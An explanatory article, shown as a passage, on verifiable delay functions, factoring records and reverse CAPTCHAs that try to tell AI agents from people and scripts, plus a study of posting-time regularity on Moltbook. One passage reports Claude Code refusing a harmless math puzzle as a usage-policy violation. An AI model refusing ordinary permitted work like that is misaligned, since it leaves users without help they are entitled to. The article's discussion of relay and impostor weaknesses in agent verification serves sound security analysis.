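Pietrzak's proof repeatedly halves the problem. The prover reveals the result after T/2 squarings, which leaves two claims of half the length. The verifier uses a random number to combine them into one claim, and the process repeats until a single squaring remains. For a billion squarings, the proof contains about 30 numbers, compared with one in Wesolowski's, but the prover needs very little extra work to produce it.

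Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, timed a public program that uses Wesolowski's method. On an Apple M4 computer, a million steps took 7.02 seconds and the check took 12 milliseconds. For 100 steps, both took about 10 milliseconds, so checking saves time only for longer delays.

A delay function based on factoring also needs someone to create n and then destroy p and q. Several parties can create n jointly so that none of them learns the factors, but *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that this has proved difficult and error-prone. Structures called class groups avoid the problem because they have no secret factors to destroy, but their security depends on less-studied assumptions.

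### How much faster could a cheat be?

A lottery's organisers can choose a delay long enough that even a cheat with much faster hardware would finish too late, so they don't need to know the exact speed of the fastest machine. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes a factor of ten as a reasonable allowance, based on records for processors run above their rated speed. Cryptophage's speed advantage over Fabrot was almost twice that, so the allowance could be too small if honest participants use ordinary PCs.

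An allowance is much less useful when the delay is supposed to prove a record's age. Suppose someone presents a year's worth of sequential steps as evidence that a record is a year old. A forger whose machine is ten times faster could produce the same evidence in about five weeks.

### MinRoot

Delay functions face risks besides faster hardware. MinRoot was a candidate delay function for Ethereum, a blockchain that chooses, partly at random, which computers will add new blocks. In each period, 32 computers contribute to the random value. The last one can influence the result, as in the lottery, and a delay function would prevent this.

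MinRoot's main operation is taking a fifth root modulo a public prime of about 256 bits. The usual method takes about 256 squarings in sequence, while checking a root takes three multiplications. Because the prime is public, nobody has to destroy any secrets. MinRoot repeats the operation around a trillion times, and a general-purpose proof system makes the whole calculation quick to check. The company Supranational built a chip that computes each root in 230 nanoseconds.

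The designers claimed that nobody could compute MinRoot more than twice as fast as the standard method, even with 2¹²⁸ processors. Biryukov and colleagues showed that this was wrong. The root of a product equals the product of the roots, so parallel processors can break one difficult root into smaller ones whose answers are already known. They estimated the following speedups:

| Parallel processors | Stored values | Speedup |
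|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1.1 trillion | 3.7 times |
| 540 million | 1.1 trillion | 20 times |
| 25 quadrillion | none | 42 times |

Each processor here is a circuit about the size of one multiplier. Even so, Biryukov and colleagues don't know whether anyone could build such a machine, and their estimates leave out the time signals take to travel between processors. At a speedup of 20, each root would take about 12 nanoseconds. Light travels 3.5 metres in that time, so half a billion circuits would have to exchange their results within that distance.

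Ethereum's developers still put their plans on hold, which was sensible. They wanted a function that parallel computing couldn't speed up, and MinRoot didn't meet that requirement, whether or not anyone could exploit the weakness in practice.

### Why designers don't just use hashing

A good hash function has no convenient algebraic structure for an attacker to use, which might make repeated hashing safer than MinRoot. Cryptographers study this idea with a random oracle, an imaginary hash function that gives an unrelated random output for each new input. Hashing repeatedly with a random oracle provably takes many sequential steps, but it is difficult to check the result without repeating them.

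*Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* (Guan, Riazanov and Yuan, 2025) proved that a random oracle alone can't provide a verifiable delay function. The result also rules out any construction that uses an ordinary hash function only as a black box, by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs.

This doesn't break any delay function based on repeated squaring. It also doesn't rule out designs whose proofs use the hash function's inner workings, as general-purpose proof systems do. Those proofs take a lot of computation to produce, though, and Hoffmann's *Theory and applications of verifiable delay functions* (2025) describes repeated squaring as the basis of the only known practical VDFs.

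Designers therefore depend on algebra to make checking quick, and the same algebra gives attackers something to analyse.

### Multiplication in fewer than n log n steps

AI systems became much better at mathematics in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), one is a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though the number of nines is approximate. The previous best was n log n, which Harvey and van der Hoeven reached in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, confirming a conjecture from 1971.

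Squaring is a kind of multiplication, so the new method could make time-lock puzzles faster to solve, but only by a tiny amount. For a 2,048-bit number, log n is 11, and raising 11 to the power 0.9999999999999 lowers it by about a quarter of a trillionth. If the new method were otherwise as fast as the old one, it would have saved Fabrot about 19 of his 80 trillion squarings, or 25 microseconds in three years.

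It wouldn't be as fast, because these formulas leave out constant factors. Two methods can have the same formula when one needs twice n(log n)^0.9999999999999 operations and the other needs a million times that expression, but the-million-times method is useless for short numbers. In *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains that the new algorithm rearranges the calculation into huge batches of similar transforms and does each batch slightly faster. He calls most of the recent AI-generated algorithms "galactic", meaning their constants are too large for them to help at any practical size.

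Even Harvey and van der Hoeven's method is faster only for numbers too large for any computer to store. *WASM Karatsuba* (Henry, 2025) puts the threshold at 2^(1729¹²), a number with about 7 × 10³⁸ bits.

These formulas also count the total number of operations, but a time-lock puzzle depends on how long each squaring takes. A specialised chip can already do many parts of a squaring at once. Biryukov and colleagues estimate that a chip can complete a 256-bit modular multiplication in 0.9 nanoseconds by adding the partial products in parallel. Reducing the total number of operations might make the chip smaller without making it faster.

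In November, OpenAI published a much larger improvement for the Fourier transform, a calculation used in fast multiplication. It reduced the number of operations from about n log n to about n√(log n), and OpenAI proved that no method of the same general type could do better. The formula again leaves out the constants, so it doesn't show that a 2,048-bit squaring would be faster.

A proof that repeated squaring has no shortcut could eventually help designers of time-lock puzzles and delay functions, but none exists yet. Such a proof would have to show that factoring is hard, which would also prove P ≠ NP, an open conjecture in computer science. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. But factoring could still be easy even if P ≠ NP.

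### If somebody factors n

Faster squaring would shorten a puzzle, but anyone who knew the factors of n could solve it quickly with the setter's shortcut, whether it called for a million squarings or 2⁵⁶. With a delay function, that person could also forge proofs of wrong answers. Other people might not notice, and every puzzle that used the same n would fail at once.

In September 2026, an engineer at the company Cognition set a factoring record by factoring RSA-260, a 260-digit number, according to Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. Sixteen days later, in the same month, a researcher at Anthropic broke that record by using Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 270-digit RSA-896, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption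 Fears* (2026) attributes the 270-digit result to coordinated computing capacity, not a new algorithm.

The best known method for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.92 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

operations. By this estimate, a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. A 3,072-bit number like the one in CSAIL2019 takes nearly 4 million times as much work as a 2,048-bit one.

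These estimates would be wrong if someone found a better algorithm. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain" AI companies held unpublished results relevant to breaking codes. Rumours followed that one of these companies could factor large numbers quickly. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six AI-generated papers from Google as a likely source of the rumours. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said that the papers prove the running time of the existing number field sieve but offer no faster method.

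Aaronson then rejected the rumour of a practical fast factoring method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). On 27 November, he wrote that the breakthrough he had specific information about posed no imminent danger to any system in use, as America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reports. The evidence so far gives no reason to abandon a puzzle meant to last an hour, but it doesn't offer the same assurance for one meant to keep a diary sealed for fifty years.

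Quantum computers also threaten long-lasting puzzles. Shor's algorithm would factor n quickly on a large enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one yet. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson discusses an estimate of the size required and stresses that the estimate is not a demonstration. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) proposes puzzles that rely on physical constraints instead of the assumption that a calculation is difficult.

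### What a solved puzzle proves

A correct answer shows that somebody carried out the required steps, provided that no shortcut exists and nobody knew the factors. To convert steps into time, the verifier also has to assume a maximum speed. If the fastest machine can do ρ steps per second, T steps take at least

T/ρ seconds

The M4 computer took 7 seconds to run a million steps, but a machine 20 times faster would take about a third of a second. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova point out that measurements on an ordinary laptop can't set a limit for specialised chips or rented computers.

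The verifier also needs to know when the work began. A solver who chooses the input can finish the computation months before publishing the answer, and a timestamp on the answer shows only when it was published. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova therefore mix an unpredictable public value into the input and have independent witnesses record when that value appeared and when the answer arrived.

They use these records, unusually, to show that a solver was faster than expected. If a million steps should take at least 7 seconds and a valid answer arrives after 2, no machine within the assumed speed limit could have computed all the steps after the challenge appeared. The solver may have a faster chip, or it may have obtained the factors, which would let it skip the steps. A late answer shows even less, as in other timed tests.

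Hoffmann describes proofs that expire, which also combine sequential work with a clock. Anyone can forge such a proof by doing T sequential steps, so it is convincing only if the verifier knows that too little time has passed to forge it. The signer can later deny having made it.

When exact timing matters, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner recommend trusted agents instead of puzzles. Each agent publishes a new secret at a fixed interval, such as every hour, and the sender encrypts the message so that the recipient needs the secrets published at a chosen time to open it. The sender can require secrets from several agents, so that one dishonest agent can't open the message early. The recipient can open the message at the chosen time, but only if enough agents remain honest and available.

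One solved puzzle doesn't show how many processors a solver has, since extra processors hardly speed up the solution. Monfared and colleagues therefore ran many independent delay functions at once on a graphics processor to get evidence that it was busy. The steps within each function still had to run in order, but together the functions could keep the whole chip busy.

An answer also doesn't identify its solver. Fabrot and Cryptophage worked on LCS35 with different machines and software, but the correct answer was the same number for both. More generally, Yesmukhanov and Tlessova prove that if two provers produce identical kinds of valid answers, no test of the answers alone can tell the provers apart.

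## Can a time limit show that the other party is an AI agent?

Two provers who give the same correct answer may differ in how quickly they can give it, and reverse CAPTCHAs rely on this difference. An ordinary CAPTCHA sets a task that is easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters. A reverse CAPTCHA is meant to admit AI agents and keep humans out, usually by setting a time limit too short for a person. By late 2026, developers had published at least ten reverse CAPTCHAs.

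By default, BOTCHA asks a visitor to compute five hashes within half a second and answer three questions. It describes the questions as ones that only language models can answer, but they are logic puzzles, analogies and questions about code, which people can answer too. newtro's *MoltBotcha*, a separate project also called BOTCHA, sets 50 sums with a limit of one second. Humanproof's *Reverse CAPTCHA API* allows three seconds for a calculation. MoltCaptcha asks for a text of a given length whose character codes add up to a given total. The software company monday.com has also published a reverse CAPTCHA, *HATCHA*.

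### Fifty sums in a second

A short script can pass many of these tests, as Xu and colleagues point out, so a correct answer shows that the other party is automated but not that it is an AI agent. According to the projects' own documentation, newtro's sample client works out the sums with ordinary code and never calls a language model, and BOTCHA supplies a client library that solves its challenges automatically.

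The very short limits make this worse, because they leave a language model hardly any time to take part. By Xu and colleagues' figures, a model writes 50 to 200 tokens per second. Fifty answers with separators come to at least 100 tokens, so the model would need between half a second and two seconds just to write them. newtro expects a real agent to finish in under 100 milliseconds. At those speeds, an agent can finish in time only by having a script do the sums.

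METTLE is more ambitious, with twelve groups of tests. One group sets chained reasoning problems with time limits under 100 milliseconds. In others, the visitor has to predict its own next response or explain whose goals it is pursuing. Visitors who pass enough tests earn badges such as "METTLE-verified autonomous" and "METTLE-verified safe". But according to its documentation, anyone who reads the source code knows the possible answers to the fixed challenges. In one additional group, Claude writes new problems for each session, but no badge requires it. An operator can also run the whole test on its own computer and sign the result with its own key. This is fine for development, but a stranger would have to trust the operator. The package had 134 downloads a week, so few people can be relying on it yet.

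ClawHub's *MoltCaptcha* (2026), a page in a directory of add-ons for agents, includes an audit that found the add-on safe to install. The audit recommended it only as a novelty or an extra signal, not for controlling access. That is sensible advice for most of these tests.

### Two trains and a bird

Browser Use, a company that helps agents operate web browsers, tried a puzzle that requires some reading (AI Beat, *prove you are a robot*, April 2026). An agent requesting a free API key received a word problem with its numbers spelled out in a randomly chosen language and its text scrambled with stray symbols, odd spacing and alternating capitals.

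*Prove You Are a Robot*, by Secilmis, gives a numerical example in Toki Pona, an invented language. Two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour until they meet. The trains meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird covers 11,600/118 miles, or about 98.31.

The puzzle did not separate agents from people very well. In an online discussion, one user reported that Claude Code refused to answer because the request appeared to violate its usage policy, and another said the model Gemma 4 went into an endless loop. A third user got a version with the numbers in Chinese characters and solved it mostly by hand. Another commenter said at least 100 million people could probably read that version.

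None of this troubled the developers much. lukasec explained in *Prove you are a robot* that they wanted to let in everyone's agents and keep out scripts that collect API keys in bulk. They didn't mind if a person used an agent to solve the puzzle, and people could sign up in the ordinary way anyway. By August 2026 Browser Use had retired the experiment, and its notice tells most users to create an API key and give it to their agent instead.

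### Three linked rounds of reading

Xu and colleagues published aCAPTCHA in March 2026 to test for more than automation. It tests, within a time limit, the three capabilities that they expect of an agent:

- action, which in the web version means fetching pages and submitting answers;
- reasoning, such as understanding a text and drawing conclusions from it;
- memory of earlier rounds.

An ordinary script fails on reasoning and a person on speed, so the time limit has to satisfy

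T_agent ≪ τ ≪ T_human

where T_agent and T_human are the times an agent and a person need, and ≪ means "much less than".

Xu and colleagues chose reading as the task because psychologists have measured how fast people read, and because a program can generate new texts and check short answers automatically. They rejected general-knowledge quizzes and hard mathematics, since nobody has a good estimate of the shortest time a person would need for either.

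The test has three rounds, each with a new text and a question about it. In a published example, the first text is a laboratory report on five enzymes with unusual readings, and the prover has to name the one whose reading persisted. The report explains away the other four, but a preliminary note in a later paragraph incorrectly identifies one of them as the answer. The second text refers to the first indirectly, with a phrase such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and may revise the first text's conclusion. The third refers to both. The prover has to remember the earlier texts to understand the later questions, so it can't give the rounds to three separate helpers to solve at the same time.

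The server accepts a prover only if all three answers are correct and each arrives in time. Before checking the limit, it subtracts the network's round-trip time from each response time so that distant agents aren't at a disadvantage.

Pechnicki's *Academics Just Formalized "Reverse CAPTCHAs"* presents a program called imrobot as a working implementation of the idea in *aCAPTCHA*. But imrobot requires visitors to carry out a list of fixed operations, such as reversing a string, shifting its letters and hashing the result. Xu and colleagues had excluded purely computational tasks because a script can do them without reasoning.

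### How fast could a person be?

The estimate of 148 seconds for a person assumes the average text of 682 tokens. The texts in the prototype vary a lot in length, though, and by the same formula a person who gets the shortest, with 352 tokens, needs much less time:

352/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 82 seconds

The table gives the results for the shortest, average and longest texts. The last column is for someone who reads 300 words per minute and types 120.

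| Text | At the standard speeds | Fast reader and typist |
|---|---|---|
| 352 tokens | 82 s | 57 s |
| 682 tokens | 148 s | 106 s |
| 1,124 tokens | 236 s | 173 s |

Even 57 seconds is nearly four times the 15-second limit, so a person who reads the whole text unaided will almost certainly fail. The formula leaves out thinking time, so most people would take even longer than it predicts, though it may overestimate the time for someone who skims.

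Xu and colleagues simulated 500 human attempts instead of using volunteers, and the median time was about 250 seconds. They capped reading speed at 5 tokens per second, or about 225 words per minute, because technical prose takes longer to understand. This cap is slightly below the average reading speed for English non-fiction, so the simulation includes no fast readers.

This matters for the range of safe limits they derive from it, 16 to 89 seconds. A verifier who chose 80 seconds to allow for slow agents would exclude nearly everyone in the simulation, but a fast reader with the shortest text would finish with 23 seconds to spare. The limit should depend on each text's length, as it does in the general design, but the prototype used 15 seconds for every text.

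### Twenty sessions with one agent

The median of 7.1 seconds comes from 20 sessions, all with one agent, Claude Code. Xu and colleagues gave it the server's address and a plain-language description of the task. In 18 of the sessions, every recorded round took less than 15 seconds.

That figure of 18 reflects only speed. The server ended a session at the first wrong answer, and the 20 sessions produced 47 recorded rounds instead of the full 60. If the server recorded failed rounds, each shortened session lost at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions stopped early and at most 13 passed. If it didn't record them, at least five stopped early. The share of genuine agents that the test rejected, δ, was therefore at least a quarter in this trial, and probably more than a third.

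Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent completes the test "reliably", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the texts, so it may have found them easier than another model would. In the introduction, they promise trials with several language models, but they report results only for Claude Opus 4.6.

No script took the test either. Xu and colleagues treat scripts as excluded "by architectural construction", which brings in their security proof.

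### What the proof assumes

The proof of soundness begins with an assumption about every party that lacks at least one of the three capabilities:

Pr[the party solves a challenge within τ] ≤ ε

It concludes that for every such party

Pr[the party passes the test] ≤ ε

But passing the test just means solving a challenge within τ, so the conclusion repeats the assumption. In the argument between them, a hypothetical person receives a challenge, gives it to the supposed cheat and returns the cheat's answer.

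Cryptographers use arguments of this form to connect a new scheme to an older problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. For example, a proof that breaking a scheme would require factoring a large number is evidence that the scheme is hard to break, because factoring has resisted attack for decades. Here the older problem and the new one are both whether a script without reasoning can answer the questions, and only experiments with scripts can settle that.

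Such experiments are awkward to interpret, because anything that shows all three capabilities in time counts as an agent. If a clever script passes, Xu and colleagues could say either that the test has failed or that the script has turned out to be an agent. The claim of soundness has content only if the verifier has some other way to decide which scripts can reason. (The definition also has an odd consequence in the other direction. Claude Code took longer than 15 seconds in two sessions, and in those rounds it did not count as an agent.)

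In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026), two of the researchers behind aCAPTCHA, gave eight language models and two simple scripts the same 100 reading questions on texts of about 820 words. The models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly overall, with individual scores between 85% and 100%. A script that looked for words from the question and picked a nearby answer got 21% right, and one that extracted facts with fixed patterns got 4%.

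This is the best evidence so far that such questions can distinguish models from scripts. The better script would still pass a single question about one time in five. If a verifier asked three unrelated, equally hard questions, that script would pass all three about 1% of the time and the models about 90%. But the researchers wrote both scripts themselves and kept them simple, so a determined programmer might do better than 21% on a single question. Xu and Li suggest discarding questions that simple scripts can answer. They also warn that the verifier must keep its templates secret and replace them from time to time, because a bot whose owner knew the templates could answer by fixed rules.

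### A person with an agent

Xu and colleagues consider four kinds of attacker:

1. A person working alone, who is too slow.
2. A person with a language model as an assistant. They argue that if the person handles any step, the whole chain takes longer than τ.
3. A script that forwards questions to a language model but has no means of acting on its own.
4. Anything that shows all three capabilities in time. This could be an agent with bad intentions, a forwarding script with tools added, or a person with suitable tools.

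They say the test excludes everyone except the attackers in the last group. That seems right for a person working alone, but nobody has timed a person with an assistant. The models in Xu and Li's experiment took a median of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds to answer, which under a 15-second limit would leave the person roughly 9 to 13 seconds for everything else. The distinction between a forwarding script and the last group is very thin, because the prototype requires only receiving a text and submitting an answer over the web. A script that can do both already belongs in the last group.

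The last group includes the most likely impostor, a person who tells an agent what to do. Suppose a salesman wants to join a marketplace for agents and has his own agent take the entrance test. The agent reads the texts, answers in seven seconds and gets in, and from then on the salesman dictates every offer it makes. The test worked correctly, because the salesman and his software together count as an agent by definition. Distance bounding has the same problem, called terrorist fraud, in which a willing helper supplies what the prover lacks. Here the helper is a program the salesman may already pay for.

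A pass is also evidence only about the seconds of the test. With BOTCHA, an agent that solves the challenge receives a one-hour token and a link it can give to "your human", who can click it to get access in an ordinary browser. Xu and Li point out that a client could use a model for the challenge and a script for everything after it. More frequent tests would make this more expensive but would also burden every honest agent.

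A pass can't show that the agent acts on its own initiative, or that it is honest, since an agent with bad intentions reads just as well as one with good intentions. It also can't show which model is answering. In Xu and Li's experiment, seven of the eight models answered between 95% and 100% of the questions correctly, and most of them would easily answer all three questions in an aCAPTCHA session.

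A person can pass the test by using an agent, and how much this matters depends on the verifier's purpose. Browser Use wanted to stop scripts from collecting thousands of free keys, so it had no reason to keep out a person with an agent, who is a customer. The operator of a network meant only for agents, such as Moltbook, may want to know whether people are writing the posts, and a reading test at sign-up doesn't show that.

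### Do faster models widen the gap?

Xu and colleagues argue that their test will become more reliable over time, because language models keep getting faster while people's reading speed stays the same. Ordinary CAPTCHAs, by contrast, became less reliable as programs caught up with people.

The argument is correct for people working alone. But a person with an assistant benefits from faster models too. If a model needs T seconds to answer and the person needs h seconds to pass the text and the answer along, a time limit can separate this pair from an agent that uses the same model only if

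T < τ < T + h

If the limit τ stays at 15 seconds, the person has 8 seconds to spare with a model that takes 7 seconds and 13 with a model that takes 2. Faster models therefore make this kind of cheating easier unless the verifier lowers τ to match.

Lowering the time limit shuts out slower agents. In October, Qwen3.8-Flash answered all 100 of Xu and Li's questions correctly but took a median of 6.1 seconds. A 4-second limit would reject it most of the time and admit MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which took 1.4 seconds but got 15 questions wrong. A strict limit therefore favours speed over accuracy, and a verifier that accepts unknown agents can't assume they all run the fastest models.

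Better tools also reduce h. Once a person's software reads the challenge and submits the answer automatically, h is practically zero and no value of τ separates that person from an agent. People already use agents this way. So the gap widens only between agents and people who read the challenge themselves, and there was already little doubt that agents are faster than they are.

### Dropping the stopwatch

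By October the aim had changed. Xu and Li ask only for evidence that a language model took part in an interaction, so a person who uses one qualifies. Their main description of the challenge sets no time limit. Its purpose is closer to that of proof-of-work. A script can submit junk with almost no computation, but a client that must run a model uses an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge. The server needs about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer.

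A user discussing Browser Use's puzzle had already asked what stops the owner of a script from calling a language model a thousand times. Xu and Li accept that nothing does, and that the practical value of such a test depends on whether the added cost makes large-scale abuse unprofitable. They haven't estimated how high that cost would have to be.

They also looked for agents in ordinary browsing, without any challenge. Twelve people, three agents and six scripted bots carried out shopping tasks on a test website. These are the median times:

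| Visitor | From first to last request | Between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 39 s | 0.6 s |
| Agent | 44 s | 3.2 s |
| Bot | 4 s | 0.4 s |

On this task the people were slightly faster than the agents. aCAPTCHA depends on a wide gap in speed between agents and people, which exists when they read long texts but disappears when they have to click through a shop. The agents paused longer between requests, but Xu and Li consider such timing patterns unreliable because they are easy to alter.

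Combining 40 measurements, such as scrolling, pointer movements and timing, worked much better. The best of four classifiers labelled all 600 test visits correctly, but only 24 of those visits came from people, and the same four people made them all. The same nine automated programs appeared in both the training and test data, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar agent.

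### Two agents test each other

In aCAPTCHA's basic form a server tests a visitor. Two agents that meet for the first time may each want to test the other, and Xu and colleagues propose a version for this. They package the verifier's part as a skill, a set of instruction files that an agent can read and follow. An agent with the skill

1. writes a dense technical text and a question with one short answer;
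2. gives both to a separate run of a language model without the expected answer, and discards the challenge if the model reaches a different one;
3. sends the challenge to the other agent and starts timing;
4. accepts if the right answer arrives within a limit that it has chosen itself, typically some tens of seconds.

If both agents have the skill, they test each other at the same time. An agent doesn't need the skill to be tested, because it can already read and answer. The buyer's agent in the gearbox example followed roughly this procedure.

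In this version, neither agent needs a central authority or any earlier arrangement, and the instructions can be public because each challenge is new. New challenges are an advantage over the server version, whose 540 possible sessions all draw on the same 20 sets of texts. Xu and colleagues say that a set should be retired once it has been exposed.

But they haven't tried the mutual version, in which each agent challenges the other, and it takes longer. At 50 to 200 tokens per second, an agent needs 5 to 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token text, and then has to check its own challenge before sending it. An agent that can't write good questions will also test the other agent poorly, even if it answers questions well.

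Mutual testing doesn't prevent relays either. A party with no abilities of its own could in principle pass messages between two genuine agents, like Conway's novice between the two grandmasters. With limits of tens of seconds, neither agent would notice the added delay.

An agent could instead judge the other party from ordinary conversation, but language models have not been good at this. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and language models talked in groups for a limited time and then guessed which of the others were human. The models often mistook other AI agents for people, even though the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the human ones.

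Models do better at recognising copies of themselves. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), nine models questioned an unknown partner that was either another copy of the same model or a different model imitating it. Guessing would be right half the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude judged correctly in 40% of cases after one exchange and in 90% after three or more. Gemini nearly always fooled Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, however many questions Ministral asked.

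This test comes closer than a reading test to showing which model is answering, but the results varied greatly between pairs of models and depended on what the imitator knew. After Gemini had asked a real copy of Claude one question before the test, Claude could no longer tell Gemini from a real copy. Mitropolsky and colleagues allow such questions only before the test, because an imitator that could reach a real copy during the test would forward everything to it.

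## Can posting times show whether an AI account acts on its own?

A timed entrance test covers only a few seconds, and a person can start dictating an agent's messages as soon as the agent passes. An account's posting times over days or weeks might show more. In 2026 researchers tried this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The gaps they measured between posts lasted minutes or hours, unlike the milliseconds between tokens that can help identify a model.

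### 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents may post and people watch, opened at the end of January 2026. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. Posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness or founded a lobster-themed religion attracted worldwide attention.

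Within days of the launch, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of 88 each. A person could publish a post as an "agent" with an ordinary web request, and the site had no way to distinguish it from a post by an AI.

Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures don't establish who wrote the posts, because someone with 88 agents may leave them all to run unattended and someone with one agent may dictate every word. Most registered accounts also seem to have been silent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found posts or comments from only 55,932 accounts up to 10 February.

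Later ownership figures are quite different. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that owned Moltbook agents, and all but eight owned just one. The researchers conclude that there were no bot farms. But 71% of these X accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person could have set up many of them.

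Moltbook asks a human owner to vouch for each agent by email and with a post on X. From 8 February, a new agent could make only 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours, and average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4. From 25 February, agents also had to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible, though trusted agents are exempt according to a copy of the site's instructions on skills.cat.

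In the week after the puzzle was introduced, daily posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook had relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it didn't stop the spam. It also couldn't have shown whether a person was dictating an agent's posts, because the agent could solve a sum either way.

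Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site has kept growing. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

### A four-hour heartbeat

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. When the site opened, it instructed agents to check in every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would therefore post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would disrupt the pattern.

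Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average. Gaps of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 hours have an average of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the coefficient is about 0.04. Gaps of 0.5, 1 and 12 hours have an average of 4.5 hours and a standard deviation of about 5.3, which gives 1.2. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare accounts that post at different rates.

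Li left out comments, because an agent can respond at any time when another agent mentions it. Accounts also needed at least five posts. Of the 55,932 accounts, 9,838 qualified, and the 226,938 posts in the data gave these results:

| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

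Li used this classification to argue that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. For six popular themes, such as consciousness and the lobster religion, Li looked for the first account to post about each. Timing could classify four of these accounts. Three were irregular, one was unclear and none was regular. But with only 15.3% of accounts in the regular group, four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time:

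0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51

The absence of regular accounts among the four is therefore very weak evidence about who started the themes.

### Irregular without any help

An agent that wakes regularly doesn't necessarily post regularly, because each time it wakes it decides whether it has anything to post. Suppose it posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has an average of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

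CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a coefficient of about 0.71, which Li would call unclear. To get below 0.5, it has to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. Li's autonomous group therefore leaves out agents that run entirely by themselves but post less often than that.

Skipped posts alone can't push the coefficient above 1, but other ordinary behaviour can. An agent that repeatedly writes three posts a minute apart and then sleeps for four hours has a coefficient of about 1.4. A change of schedule can also raise the coefficient. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that on 5 February the site changed the heartbeat from every few hours to every 30 minutes. This was in the middle of Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half hour for two days would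 have a coefficient of about 1.2, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

Plainly automated accounts do post at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 busiest accounts still active in March and classed 99 of them as irregular, with coefficients of 0.7 or more. Yet the typical gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. These accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses.

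This shows that a fully automated account can have a high coefficient, though it doesn't directly refute Li, since Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and set a lower threshold for irregularity. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) provides similar evidence for agents that browse the web. ChatGPT's agent had the most variable gaps between requests, while Gemini's was slow but even. The researchers attribute such patterns mainly to how the agent system is designed.

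### Looking for confirmation

Li did not know for certain who controlled any of the accounts, so the classification needed support from other evidence. The content of the posts and the owners' profiles on X did not provide it. Timing had no significant association with those profiles or with promotional language and similar signs in the posts. The strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

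A version of the paper dated five days earlier, which used fewer posts and a looser minimum, had found a match. In that version, 18.3% of the most regular accounts belonged to X users with no followers, compared with 28.5% of the most irregular accounts. Li presented this as confirmation of the method. When the match disappeared, Li argued that timing, content and ownership measure different aspects of human involvement. Li may well be right, but in that case the original match shouldn't have counted as confirmation either.

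One comparison of content still supported the method. When Li grouped posts by meaning, the groups dominated by irregular accounts contained more spam and scored 2.8 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for the more regular groups. One irregular group consisted of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma". A person may have ordered those posts, but an unattended spam program also produces identical text.

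### The shutdown

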